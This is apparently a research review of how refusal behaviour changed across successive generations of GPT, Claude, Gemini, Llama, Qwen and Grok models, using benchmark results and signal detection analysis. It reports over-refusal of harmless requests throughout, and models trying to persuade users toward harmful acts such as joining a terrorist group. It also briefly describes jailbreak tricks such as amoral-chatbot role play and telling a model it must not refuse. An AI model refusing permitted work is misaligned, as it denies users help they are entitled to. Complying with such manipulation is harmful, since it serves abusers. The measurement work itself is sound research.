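Both d′ and c depend on the test as well as the model. Harder prompts lower d′, and c is measured from the midpoint between the two groups of requests, so changing the prompts moves its zero point. Dong and colleagues conclude that thresholds calculated from yes-or-no labels cannot be compared across benchmarks. The definition of a refusal matters too. In Gondil's study, GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour better than Llama 3.1 405B when partial refusals counted as refusals, and much worse when they did not. Values of c are therefore comparable only between models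 that answered the same prompts and were scored by the same judge, as in the 2024 OR-Bench results.

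## What did the benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 record?

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They compiled 100 sensitive questions that, in their view, neither model should answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%.

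OpenAI's two main models therefore moved in opposite directions within three months, although the rise for GPT-3.5 was only six questions and could be chance. GPT-4 also became harder to trick. When the researchers put each question inside a popular jailbreak prompt that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%.

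GPT-4 also stopped answering many questions with no obvious danger. In March it answered 97.6% of 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, but in June it answered only 22.1%. Asked about America's future importance in the world, the June snapshot replied that it had no personal opinions. Some people would want a chatbot not to give opinions on such questions, so this isn't clearly over-refusal. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. They had only two snapshots of each model, so they could measure a change but not whether it later reversed.

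### Two larger benchmarks

Two benchmarks released in 2024 covered many more models. For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues generated 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as privacy, violence and self-harm, and had Mixtral rewrite each one five ways. The 80,000 rewrites that passed their check for harmlessness became the main list. Those that failed went into the harmful collection, so some prompts there are fairly mild. One asks how to gain followers in ways that break a website's community guidelines.

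The labels marking prompts as harmless seem sound. Two experts reviewed the hard list, which has 1,319 prompts in its final form, and flagged 38 of them. On a second look, the researchers considered only about nine debatable. They tested 32 models from eight families at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output. GPT-4 classified the responses to the hard and harmful prompts, and a keyword rule classified the rest.

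*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) focused on harmful compliance. Earlier collections contained many prompts about fraud and few about self-harm, so the team assembled 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, and tested 56 models. They trained a small Mistral model on 2,640 human labels to judge the responses. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did, and one pass took about 11 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for GPT-4o.

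SORRY-Bench has no harmless prompts, so its results can't provide d′ or c.

### Five model lines on OR-Bench

The table shows the OR-Bench results for five model lines. Cui and colleagues published the two rates, one for the hard harmless prompts and one for the harmful prompts. The d′ and c values come from applying the signal detection formulas to those rates, which Cui and colleagues did not do.

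| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | 57.4% | 5.3% | 1.43 | −0.90 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 38.4% | 7.9% | 1.71 | −0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | 12.7% | 37.9% | 1.45 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 12.1% | 7.0% | 2.65 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 12.7% | 3.5% | 2.95 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 15.1% | 2.53 | +0.23 |
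| GPT-4o-08-06 | 13.0% | 14.0% | 2.21 | +0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 0.3% | 1.00 | −2.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% | 21.3% | 1.11 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% | 2.41 | +0.68 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | 21.3% | 2.09 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 0.6% | 1.34 | −1.84 |
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | 0.0% | about 0.4 | about −3.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.4% | 0.3% | 1.16 | −2.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% | 2.04 | −0.86 |

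(Claude 2.1 answered none of the harmful prompts, so its values include the log-linear correction.)

The values for GPT-3.5-turbo confirm that OpenAI reduced one type of error mainly by accepting more of the other. Between the March 2023 and January 2024 snapshots, the threshold rose by 1.32 units, while separation ended almost exactly where it had started.

The June 2023 snapshot was the best of the three at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The category percentages imply that it answered 18 more harmful prompts than the March snapshot, 17 of them sexual. On all other subjects combined, OpenAI had reduced over-refusal with only one more harmful answer. The January snapshot then answered far more harmful prompts in every category. A Stanford lab re-scored 150 prompts from each of two lists by Cui and colleagues, using a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, and found the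 same order. The March, June and January snapshots handled 61%, 83% and 72% of the prompts correctly.

Llama became more lenient at both steps. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the threshold rose by 2.0 units and separation (d′) hardly changed, though Llama 2's d′ is approximate because the model answered only two harmful prompts. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, over-refusal fell by 35 points, harmful answers rose by only 9 points, and d′ rose from 1.1 to 2.4. In the 8-billion-parameter models, d′ also rose, from 1.1 to 1.8.

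The change in threshold could have produced some of that gain if the curves for harmful and harmless requests differ in width. To have produced all of it, the slope that measures this difference would have to be about 0.17, far below the typical values in Cacioli's tests. Llama 3.1 70B therefore probably distinguished the two kinds of request better than its predecessor.

Claude also became more lenient at each step. Its early values are unreliable because Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet refused nearly everything on both lists, and at such extremes a few responses can change d′ considerably. Gemini became stricter between versions 1.0 and 1.5, with its threshold falling by 2.1 units. Its separation fell too, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's over-refusal looks worse because it was one of the models whose refusals were used to decide which prompts counted as hard.

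Across all 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This compares models rather than generations, but it fits the pattern within most of these lines, where the threshold moved much more than separation did. Meta was loosening its models while Google was tightening its own, so these developers were not following a common cycle, which matters for anyone who wants to pool several lines.

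### The only reversals were in GPT-4

Among these lines, only GPT-4 changed direction on OR-Bench. Its threshold moved by −0.18, +0.57 and −0.21. Each step is larger than its margin of error, which is between ±0.11 and ±0.13, assuming the two models' answers are independent samples.

The −0.18 step probably doesn't count as a swing. An earlier preview from November 2023 answered 10.0% of the harmful prompts, so the line already seems to have been getting stricter. That leaves two swings, of 0.57 and 0.21. The second is clearly smaller, but a second swing would be smaller than the first half the time by chance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o also may not belong to one series, since GPT-4o was a new model rather than an update.

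The average also combines categories that moved in opposite directions. Between the original GPT-4o and the August version, the share of harmful privacy prompts answered fell from 17.5% to 1.6%, while the share of sexual ones rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. Overall, the share of harmful prompts answered fell by only one percentage point. Most of the change in the threshold came from refusals of harmless prompts, which nearly doubled.

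A change in the test may have contributed to GPT-4o's last step. Judging by the published percentages, the August GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama 3.1 models answered a revised list of prompts. In the self-harm category of the hard set, the rates for all the earlier models are multiples of 1/69 and those for the later models are multiples of 1/63, which suggests the category went from 69 prompts to 63. The harmful list seems to have shrunk from 681 prompts to about 655. If the old and new lists mostly overlap, the revision cannot explain Llama 3.1's large gain, but it makes GPT-4o's small step less certain.

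### The easy prompts give different step sizes

OR-Bench's full list of 80,000 prompts gives a different impression of how large the steps were:

| Model | Refused, full list | Refused, hard list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 2.4% | 38.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 52.9% | 99.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.8% | 94.4% |

On the hard list, GPT-3.5-turbo improved by 19 points in the first step and 26 in the second. On the full list, nearly all of its improvement came in the first step and only 1.5 points in the second, so that list alone could suggest that OpenAI had almost finished correcting the problem by June 2023. For Claude, the hard list is the misleading one, because its scores there were so close to 100% that they hid most of a 32-point improvement on ordinary borderline prompts.

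The difference between the judges explains only a little of this. In a sample of responses from the June GPT-3.5-turbo, the keyword rule used to score the full list counted about 5 points fewer refusals than GPT-4 did as a judge. Cui and colleagues consider the full list a better guide to normal use and the hard list an amplified version of it.

The full-list over-refusal rates in the paper's text are too high. The text reports 49% for the March GPT-3.5-turbo and 73% for Claude 2.1, but the overall rates in the accompanying table are 34.7% and 52.9%. The higher figures appear to cover only the prompts about illegal activity, for which the table lists 49.3% and 73.7%.

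### The snapshot that OR-Bench skipped

Most of the large changes went in the same direction on both benchmarks. Xie and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama fulfilled 12% of unsafe instructions in version 2 and 35% in version 3. The rate fell from 33% for Gemini Pro to 7% for the Gemini 1.5 models, and GPT-4o fulfilled more unsafe instructions than any earlier GPT-4 model. OR-Bench shows all three changes in the same direction.

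The results for GPT-3.5-turbo are inconsistent. SORRY-Bench has results for OpenAI's November 2023 snapshot (1106), but OR-Bench does not. The table shows how often each snapshot answered harmful prompts. It includes scores from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, as Xie and colleagues list them. A dash means the researchers gave no figure.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
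|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2% | 8% | – | – |
| OR-Bench | 5.3% | 7.9% | – | 37.9% |
| SORRY-Bench | – | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| HarmBench | – | 21.3% | 33.0% | – |

According to SORRY-Bench, the November snapshot was much stricter than the June one, and OpenAI then loosened the model again in January. The 16-point fall is well outside the margin of error for 440 prompts, and the 5-point rise is just outside it. OR-Bench skipped the November snapshot, so it could not have detected this reversal.

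If the SORRY-Bench results are right and the small loosening from March to June in the other two tests was real, GPT-3.5-turbo would have swung 16 points towards strictness and then 5 points back. The second swing is about a third the size of the first, which looks like strong damping, but again there are only two swings to compare.

Skipping a snapshot cannot fully explain the conflicting results, however, because they also differ for the two snapshots that both benchmarks cover. From the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one, the share of harmful prompts answered rose by 30 percentage points on OR-Bench and fell by 11 on SORRY-Bench.

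A third benchmark supports OR-Bench on the direction. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, wrote 5,694 risky prompts based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and tested all four GPT-3.5-turbo snapshots. In the categories that OpenAI's own policies covered, average refusals fell from above 60% in older snapshots to below 40% in the newest. On military requests, both the November and January snapshots refused less than 10% of the time, less often than the older ones, so the November snapshot was not stricter on every subject. (Later results are harder to add to this series. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version, GPT-5.5 got a perfect score only because a separate filter blocked every prompt before the model could respond.)

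### Why the benchmarks disagree about GPT-3.5-turbo

OR-Bench used temperature 0 and SORRY-Bench used 0.7, but this difference can hardly be the reason. Cui and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved two models' refusal rates by about two points at most. When Xie and colleagues tried temperature 0 on six models, the models' rates changed by no more than five points.

It also doesn't seem to matter that SORRY-Bench consists of instructions while many of OR-Bench's prompts are questions. When Xie and colleagues rephrased their instructions as questions, the January snapshot's fulfilment rate fell by only one point.

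The system prompt is a more plausible cause. Cui and colleagues used none, while Xie and colleagues told the GPT models that they were helpful assistants. A system prompt that mentions only helpfulness can make a model stricter. One such prompt lowered fulfilment by 2 to 11 points in Xie and colleagues' tests on five Llama and Gemma models. The January GPT-3.5-turbo also seems to have been unusually sensitive to system prompts. When Cui and colleagues gave it Llama 2's safety-focused system prompt, it refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and about 55% more of the harmless ones. A one-line prompt would presumably have a much smaller effect, but it could have made the January model look stricter on SORRY-Bench than on OR-Bench.

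Twenty of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories cover topics that are only potentially inappropriate or that call for professional advice. One prompt asks for help drafting a lease for a house in New Jersey, and another asks for ways to lower high blood pressure. Many people would consider it over-refusal to decline either request. A model could therefore improve its score by refusing to give legal and medical advice, without refusing more requests for help with crime.

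The January snapshot answered 37.9% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts but only 12.7% of those in AdvBench, an older collection of harmful instructions. Cui and colleagues attribute such gaps to the greater variety of OR-Bench's prompts, which include sexual topics that several models will discuss. The AdvBench figure is much closer to SORRY-Bench's 16%, so the January snapshot may have been lax mainly about the kinds of request OR-Bench emphasises.

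But the most promising explanation is that the two benchmarks' judges defined refusal differently. OR-Bench's judge sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts any direct attempt to respond as an answer, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the response is". SORRY-Bench's judge counts a response as fulfilment only if it contains substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, and treats everything else as a refusal, including nonsense. If someone asks for an article that stereotypes an ethnic group and the model writes one about why stereotypes are harmful, OR-Bench's judge could reasonably call this an answer, but under SORRY-Bench's rules it is a refusal.

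If OpenAI had taught the January snapshot to respond this way instead of apologising, OR-Bench would show a large rise in harmful answers and SORRY-Bench would not. This would also fit the AIR-BENCH results, because Zeng and colleagues gave evasive responses half a point but left them out of the refusal rate. A model that engaged without helping would therefore appear to refuse less.

On this account, the model refused less often between June and January but also gave less real help with harmful requests. SORRY-Bench would be closer to measuring harmful compliance, and the d′ and c values for GPT-3.5-turbo would understate how well the January snapshot separated requests. The HarmBench scores are evidence against this account because they rose between June and November while SORRY-Bench's fell. But those scores come from different prompts and settings, and Xie and colleagues warn against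 comparing them directly.

Researchers could test the explanation without running the old models again. The Stanford lab that re-scored part of OR-Bench has published the raw responses, including those from the June and January snapshots. Labelling them by SORRY-Bench's rule would show how many of the January snapshot's supposedly harmful answers actually helped with the request.

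## What do the tests of successive generations from 2025 and 2026 show?

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave the same prompts to successive generations of models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Refusal behaviour often changed by several points from one release to the next, and no model line showed a series of shrinking swings. But several groups measured only over-refusal or only harmful compliance, and few tested enough releases to detect shrinking swings if they existed.

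### GPT-5 rarely refused outright, but was it more harmful?

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later their successors, on the same 726 prompts. Red teamers, people who try to provoke a model into misbehaving, wrote the prompts, half of them text only and half with an image. The prompts used tricks such as role play and telling the model that it must not refuse. Human raters scored the responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had produced them, and gave 82,256 ratings in all.

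The paper gives two conflicting sets of results for the older models. In the main text, GPT-4o's attack success rate is 6.7% with images and 4.3% without. The main text also says that GPT-5's rate of about 27% is eight points higher than GPT-4o's, which is inconsistent with both figures. An appendix gives GPT-4o's rate as 19%, which fits the eight-point rise and matches the raw counts of ratings, so the appendix is the version to rely on.

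The counts also show that an attack "succeeded" if the rating was 2 or higher, and 2 means only a minor, negligible impact. Recalculating the results from the counts with a stricter cut-off gives a different picture:

| Older → newer model | Rated at least mildly harmful | Rated at least moderately harmful | Default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 62.8% → 0.4% |
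| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 12.9% → 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 2.1% → 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 31.1% → 40.0% |

Harmful output rose for Claude and fell for Pixtral (from the French company Mistral) and Qwen at both cut-offs. For GPT, it rose at the looser cut-off and fell at the stricter one. The whole increase came from "mildly harmful" ratings, which went from 4% to 14%, while "extremely harmful" ones fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Raters often disagreed about GPT-5, mostly by one level. The second panel was also smaller, with 12 people instead of 17, and may have drawn the line between harmless and mildly harmful in a different place. At the stricter cut-off, which is closer to measuring substantive help, GPT and Claude each changed by only 2.5 points, which could be noise with 726 prompts.

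The fall in default refusals, flat statements such as "I can't help with that", is far too large to be noise. The second panel had not simply stopped using the label, because it applied it to 40% of Qwen Omni's ratings. (The paper's text describes Claude as refusing most often in both phases, but the counts contradict this.) GPT-5 almost never gave a default refusal, yet 73% of its ratings were still "not at all harmful". OpenAI seems to have replaced most flat refusals with harmless replies. A judge that looked only for refusals would have concluded that OpenAI's models had become far more permissive. Looking only for refusals may also explain why OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench disagreed about GPT-3.5-turbo.

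These results are little help in judging whether the swings are shrinking. They cover only one change of generation in each model line, so they can't show a reversal, and they skip releases such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tests also included no harmless prompts, so any change in over-refusal is unknown.

### Google became laxer on persuasion and stricter on biology

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try to persuade a user to do something harmful, such as join a terrorist group. In the team's first results, published in August 2025 by the research organisation FAR.AI, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. Six months later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. Google's models got worse, from Gemini 2.5 Pro attempting 35% of the harmful persuasion tasks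 to Gemini 3 Pro attempting nearly all of them.

How much worse Gemini 3 Pro did depended on its reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. It attempted about 90% of the harmful tasks with low effort and about 25% with high effort, which would have been an improvement on its predecessor's 35%. The wording of the prompt mattered less, as the rate was still 75% without the sentences that presented the task as research and urged the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it".

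Kowal and colleagues also tested the versions of Gemini Pro that Google released between the first 2.5 preview and Gemini 3 Pro. The attempt rate fluctuated widely from one release to the next, with no overall trend. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing swings that persist over several releases. But it covers only one kind of harmful request, and Google has since withdrawn some of the versions, so nobody can test them again.

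Google's models became much stricter on biology over roughly the same period. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 prompts about dangerous biology that a model should refuse for ordinary users, and 144 harmless prompts that it should answer. Each model received each prompt ten times, and a jury of three models judged whether the response contained what the user had asked for. The Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9–12% of the dangerous prompts, and the later Gemini 3 models refused about 45–54%. OpenAI's models also became stricter, with refusals of these prompts rising from 11–26% in the GPT-4 series to 47–73% in the GPT-5 series.

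An average over persuasion and biology could therefore have shown little change in Gemini while its behaviour on both subjects changed a great deal. Developers may be correcting one subject at a time, and if so, each subject could have its own swings.

### Over-refusal in open models

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured only over-refusal. The researchers told 16 open models to take on one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, and then gave them harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was. They used a keyword rule to count the refusals.

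Over-refusal on the offensiveness task fell from 76.5% in Llama 2 7B to 23.5% in Llama 3 8B and 6.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. The two Llama 3.2 models had rates of 1.9% and 0.1%, though they were much smaller. The changes shrank at each step, but the rate never rose, and at 6.1% it had little room left to fall.

With personas, the refusal rate of Google's Gemma instead rose from 0.2% in the original 7-billion-parameter model to 13.2% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Without a persona, Gemma 2 refused almost none of the same requests, so a test without personas would have missed the increase.

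The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas includes the same small Llama and Qwen models. The table combines the over-refusal rates from both studies, with the changes calculated before rounding. ToxiGen is a collection of harmless and hateful statements about demographic groups.

| Line | Test | Over-refusal in three generations | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3, 3.1 (7–8B) | Offensiveness task | 76.5%, 23.5%, 6.1% | −53.1 | −17.3 |
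| | OR-Bench | 10.4%, 11.1%, 3.7% | +0.7 | −7.5 |
| | ToxiGen | 6.6%, 17.1%, 8.6% | +10.5 | −8.5 |
| | XSTest | 9.8%, 4.2%, 3.8% | −5.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5, 2, 2.5 (7B) | Offensiveness task | 0.4%, 2.1%, 0.2% | +1.7 | −1.9 |
| | OR-Bench | 0.9%, 2.9%, 0.8% | +2.1 | −2.1 |
| | ToxiGen | 3.2%, 2.7%, 3.3% | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| | XSTest | 2.4%, 3.1%, 0.4% | +0.7 | −2.7 |

Llama 3 refused far more of ToxiGen's harmless statements than Llama 2 did, but fewer than half as many of XSTest's harmless prompts. A researcher who used only one of these tests could have reported either a swing towards strictness or a steady improvement, depending on which one they used.

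The evidence for a reversal in Qwen is more consistent, although the changes are small. Qwen 2 refused more than its predecessor and successor on three of the four tests, and two research teams found this using different prompts and kinds of judge. On the offensiveness task and OR-Bench, the fall in refusals after Qwen 2 was about as large as the rise before it, so there is no sign that the swings are shrinking.

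Results on the harmful prompts in OR-Bench suggest that the two changes in over-refusal in Alibaba's Qwen models were different in kind. From Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2, over-refusal rose while harmful compliance fell from 4.3% to 0.3%, the usual trade of one error for the other. In Qwen 2.5, over-refusal fell again but harmful compliance was still only 0.2%, so the model had probably become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The second change was an improvement, even though it was no smaller than the first.

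Llama's harmful-compliance rates on the same prompts were all below 0.5%. Differences that small are weak evidence, since the choice of judge can change a rate by more. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1's rate was 0.1% according to one judge and 1.1% according to another.

### How families can be stable while scores drift

Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that refusal behaviour is stable within model families across generations. But in *The Moving Target*, Fan and colleagues concluded that developers and buyers should not assume one generation's scores apply to the next, because scores change too much. Both conclusions can be true, since a family's scores can change a lot while its position relative to other families stays the same.

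In the results from Ford and colleagues, Pixtral was the most harmful line in both phases, followed by Qwen, GPT and Claude, whichever cut-off one uses. Yet the share of ratings at or above "mildly harmful" changed by 5 to 9 percentage points in every line. Someone choosing between developers could reasonably call the results stable because the ranking held, but those changes matter to someone looking for swings.

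The statistical evidence for stability is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. Al Hasan and Biswas compared the three Llama models with the three Qwen models on ToxiGen. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the families did not really differ, was 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance. Neither is below the conventional 0.05 threshold, which is unsurprising with only six models. Even a clear difference between the families would not have shown that each family was stable.

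As a measure of stability, they report that Qwen's over-refusal rates had a variance of only 0.12. The same calculation for Llama gives about 31, or a standard deviation of 5.6 points. They describe a two-point rise from Llama 2's 6.6% to Llama 3.1's 8.6%, but leave out Llama 3's 17.1%. The rate rose by more than ten points and then fell by more than eight.

Fan and colleagues also scored models' answers to questions about refusal, rather than their refusals. On their XSTest questions, compressed versions of the same three Qwen models went from the best of the four lines to the worst. Although the Qwen models rarely refused harmless requests in any generation, they could still become less accurate at answering questions about refusal.

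On XSTest, the second change was smaller than the first in all four model lines, but the other benchmarks do not show this pattern. On questions adapted from ToxiGen, the second change was smaller in only two lines, and Mistral's score fell by 5.2 points and then rose by 6.5. Over all five benchmarks, the average change was 7.45 points in the first step and 8.55 in the second. Most of these benchmarks measure truthfulness or bias rather than refusal, but they provide no evidence that model behaviour in general was becoming more stable.

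### One clear swing in six releases of Claude Opus

Comparing two swings takes at least four releases, and only one of the studies measured both errors over that many:

| Study | Longest line | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | 2 releases | No | Yes |
| Kowal and colleagues | Several Gemini Pro releases | No | Yes |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | 4 (Llama) | Yes | No |
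| Fan and colleagues | 3 | Not directly | Not directly |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 3 (Llama, Qwen) | Yes | Yes |
| *RefusalBench* | 3 (Claude Opus) | Yes | Yes |
| Marshall and colleagues | 6 (Claude Opus) | Yes | Yes |

Marshall and colleagues found that the first three of the six Claude Opus models (4, 4.1 and 4.5) refused just over 90% of the dangerous biology prompts, and the later three (4.6, 4.7 and 4.8) refused around 95%. Every version refused 11–14% of the harmless biology prompts except 4.7, which refused 21.3%. Version 4.7 therefore refused 8 to 11 percentage points more of them than 4.6, and 4.8 reversed most or all of that increase. The margin of error for comparing two models on the same 144 harmless prompts is about ±6 points, so the swing is probably real.

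The signal detection threshold c, calculated from these rates, fell from about −0.2 to −0.45 and then returned to about −0.2. Separation (d′) was slightly lower in 4.7 than in the versions before and after it. Despite the extra refusals, the share of dangerous prompts refused rose by only 1.4 points, from 94.1% to 95.5%. Most of the harmless prompts that 4.7 refused were on subjects close to the dangerous ones.

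RefusalBench, which had already recorded the tightening between 4.6 and 4.7, supports this reading. It measures discernment by subtracting the share of harmless prompts a model refuses from the share of dual-use prompts (those about dangerous organisms or toxins) it refuses. This difference was 65% smaller for Opus 4.7 than for the earlier versions, and the model was no better at catching dual-use prompts. RefusalBench did not include Opus 4.8, so only Marshall and colleagues observed the reversal.

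Six releases were not enough to test whether the swings were shrinking, because over-refusal stayed within about three points for the first four and the only clear swing came at the end. If swings were shrinking, the largest would come first. A single late swing doesn't support the idea that Anthropic's corrections were getting smaller, though it also doesn't prove that the line is becoming less stable.

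Another reason for caution is that the Opus results may reflect the filters Anthropic was running for each model in 2026, rather than how refusal behaviour changed from release to release. Marshall and colleagues tested both old and new versions in 2026, when Anthropic's filters may have differed from those in place when each version came out. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which suggested a small set of standard refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model.

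### Changes under the same model name

Filters can also change what a model refuses when there is no new release at all. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models that they had first tested only weeks earlier:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first run | Dangerous prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
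| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

With the same prompts and grading, GPT-5.5's result changed by 15 points between runs, more than twice the 6-point difference between its first run and GPT-5.4. An analyst who dated the GPT-5.5 result by the model's release would attribute the whole gap between the two models to a new generation, even though most of it could have appeared after the release. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built their tracker AI Watchman to catch this kind of change.

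Gemini became much stricter on dangerous biology, apparently because Google put a filter in front of the model. In the first run, none of Gemini's refusals came from Google's interface, the layer between the user and the model, but in July nearly all of them did. All four models' answer rates on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points, so the test measured almost no increase in Gemini's over-refusal. But most models answer nearly all of these harmless prompts, and a harder set might have revealed more over-refusal.

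Filters make it difficult to extend the older series to recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on prompts that included *OR-Bench*'s hard prompts. A filter blocked 17.4% of the *OR-Bench* prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%, for a total of 23.6%. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused 43.8%. The comparison is rough because the models belong to different tiers of Anthropic's range and the tests were not identical. Over-refusal fell by about 20 percentage points if the filter's blocks count as refusals, and by about 38 if only the model's own refusals count, though the model might also have refused some of the prompts that the filter blocked first.

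## What do continuous trackers and the tightenings of 2026 show?

Two public trackers follow refusals more closely than the benchmarks do. SpeechMap tests models as they come out, and AI Watchman sends the same prompts to the same models every two weeks. Both recorded changes of 20 percentage points or more, some of which happened without a new model. But they mainly measure whether models will engage with contentious subjects, so they provide little evidence about harmful compliance. The best-documented tightening of 2026, in the filters around Claude Fable 5, was very large in biology and parts of cybersecurity and small elsewhere.

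### Sharp reversals at xAI

SpeechMap is a volunteer project that asks models to help write contentious speech, such as political criticism. Another model classifies each response as complete, evasive or a denial, and each tested model's score is its share of complete responses. SpeechMap has collected about 569,000 responses from 269 models, or roughly 2,100 per model. That is enough to detect a difference of about 3 percentage points between two models if the responses are independent.

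A low SpeechMap score suggests over-refusal, at least to people who think models should help with such requests. A model with a high score may be good at recognising legitimate requests, or it may refuse almost nothing, and SpeechMap has no separate list of harmful requests to show which.

Its results for xAI's Grok models include two abrupt changes of direction:

| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without reasoning |
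|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 98% | – |
| grok-4-fast, at release | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| grok-4-fast, new system prompt | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98.2% | 62.6% |

Grok-4-fast was unusually strict for an xAI model at release, since most xAI models score above 90% on SpeechMap. After SpeechMap published grok-4-fast's score, xAI changed the model's system prompt and asked for a retest. The score rose by 17 points with reasoning and 20 without. If the new prompt mainly moved the refusal threshold, as in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments, grok-4-fast may also have become more likely to help with harmful requests.

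Grok 4.20 was as permissive as Grok 4 when it reasoned before answering, but much stricter when it did not. Turning reasoning off lowered its score by 36 points, more than any change between rows in the reasoning column. SpeechMap suggests that training a model to reason can alter its other behaviour, or that xAI may have adjusted refusals only in reasoning mode.

With reasoning, the score fell by 20.5 points, rose by 16.6 and then rose by another 4.1, so it reversed once. Without reasoning, it rose by 20 points and then fell by 35. The second change was larger than the first, which is the opposite of damping, but two changes are too few to establish a pattern, and the table lacks Grok 4.1 Fast, which xAI released before Grok 4.20. The sequence shows that a quick, successful correction to one model need not carry over to the next.

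SpeechMap also combines each lab's scores into an index, a six-month moving average that gives the latest releases the most weight. This shows long-term trends but hides swings. With the usual six-month weighting, if a lab's releases alternated monthly between 60% and 100%, its index would move by less than 7 points.

For the other large developers, SpeechMap's commentary gives rankings and a few scores rather than full series. Google rose from seventh to fourth among the labs between two updates, though a ranking also depends on what other labs release. Anthropic stayed near the bottom, with scores ranging from 21% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to 51% for the larger Opus 4.5. Anyone comparing models of different sizes could mistake that difference for a swing.

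OpenAI seems to have reversed direction at least once. In April 2025, dev.ua's *Developer creates test to "assess freedom of speech" in AI chatbots* reported SpeechMap's finding that OpenAI's models had become more reluctant to answer over time, and that GPT-4.1 had partly reversed this trend. The report described only the direction of these changes, so it can't show whether the swings were shrinking.

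### Changes every two weeks

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a tracker that asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. The pages cover 421 topics, most of them drawn from the Pew Research Center's research topics. The tracker uses fixed versions of the pages, so later edits cannot affect the results. It identifies refusals using a list of phrases and error messages.

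Refusals were rare, as one would expect with encyclopedia articles. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Dai and colleagues took this as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less, but much of the gap may have little to do with contentious subjects. In 69.8% of its refusals, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text, while GPT-5 did so in only 5.2%. Leaving those out reduces both rates to between 1.1% and 1.2%. (Length may not have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of very long pages without objection.)

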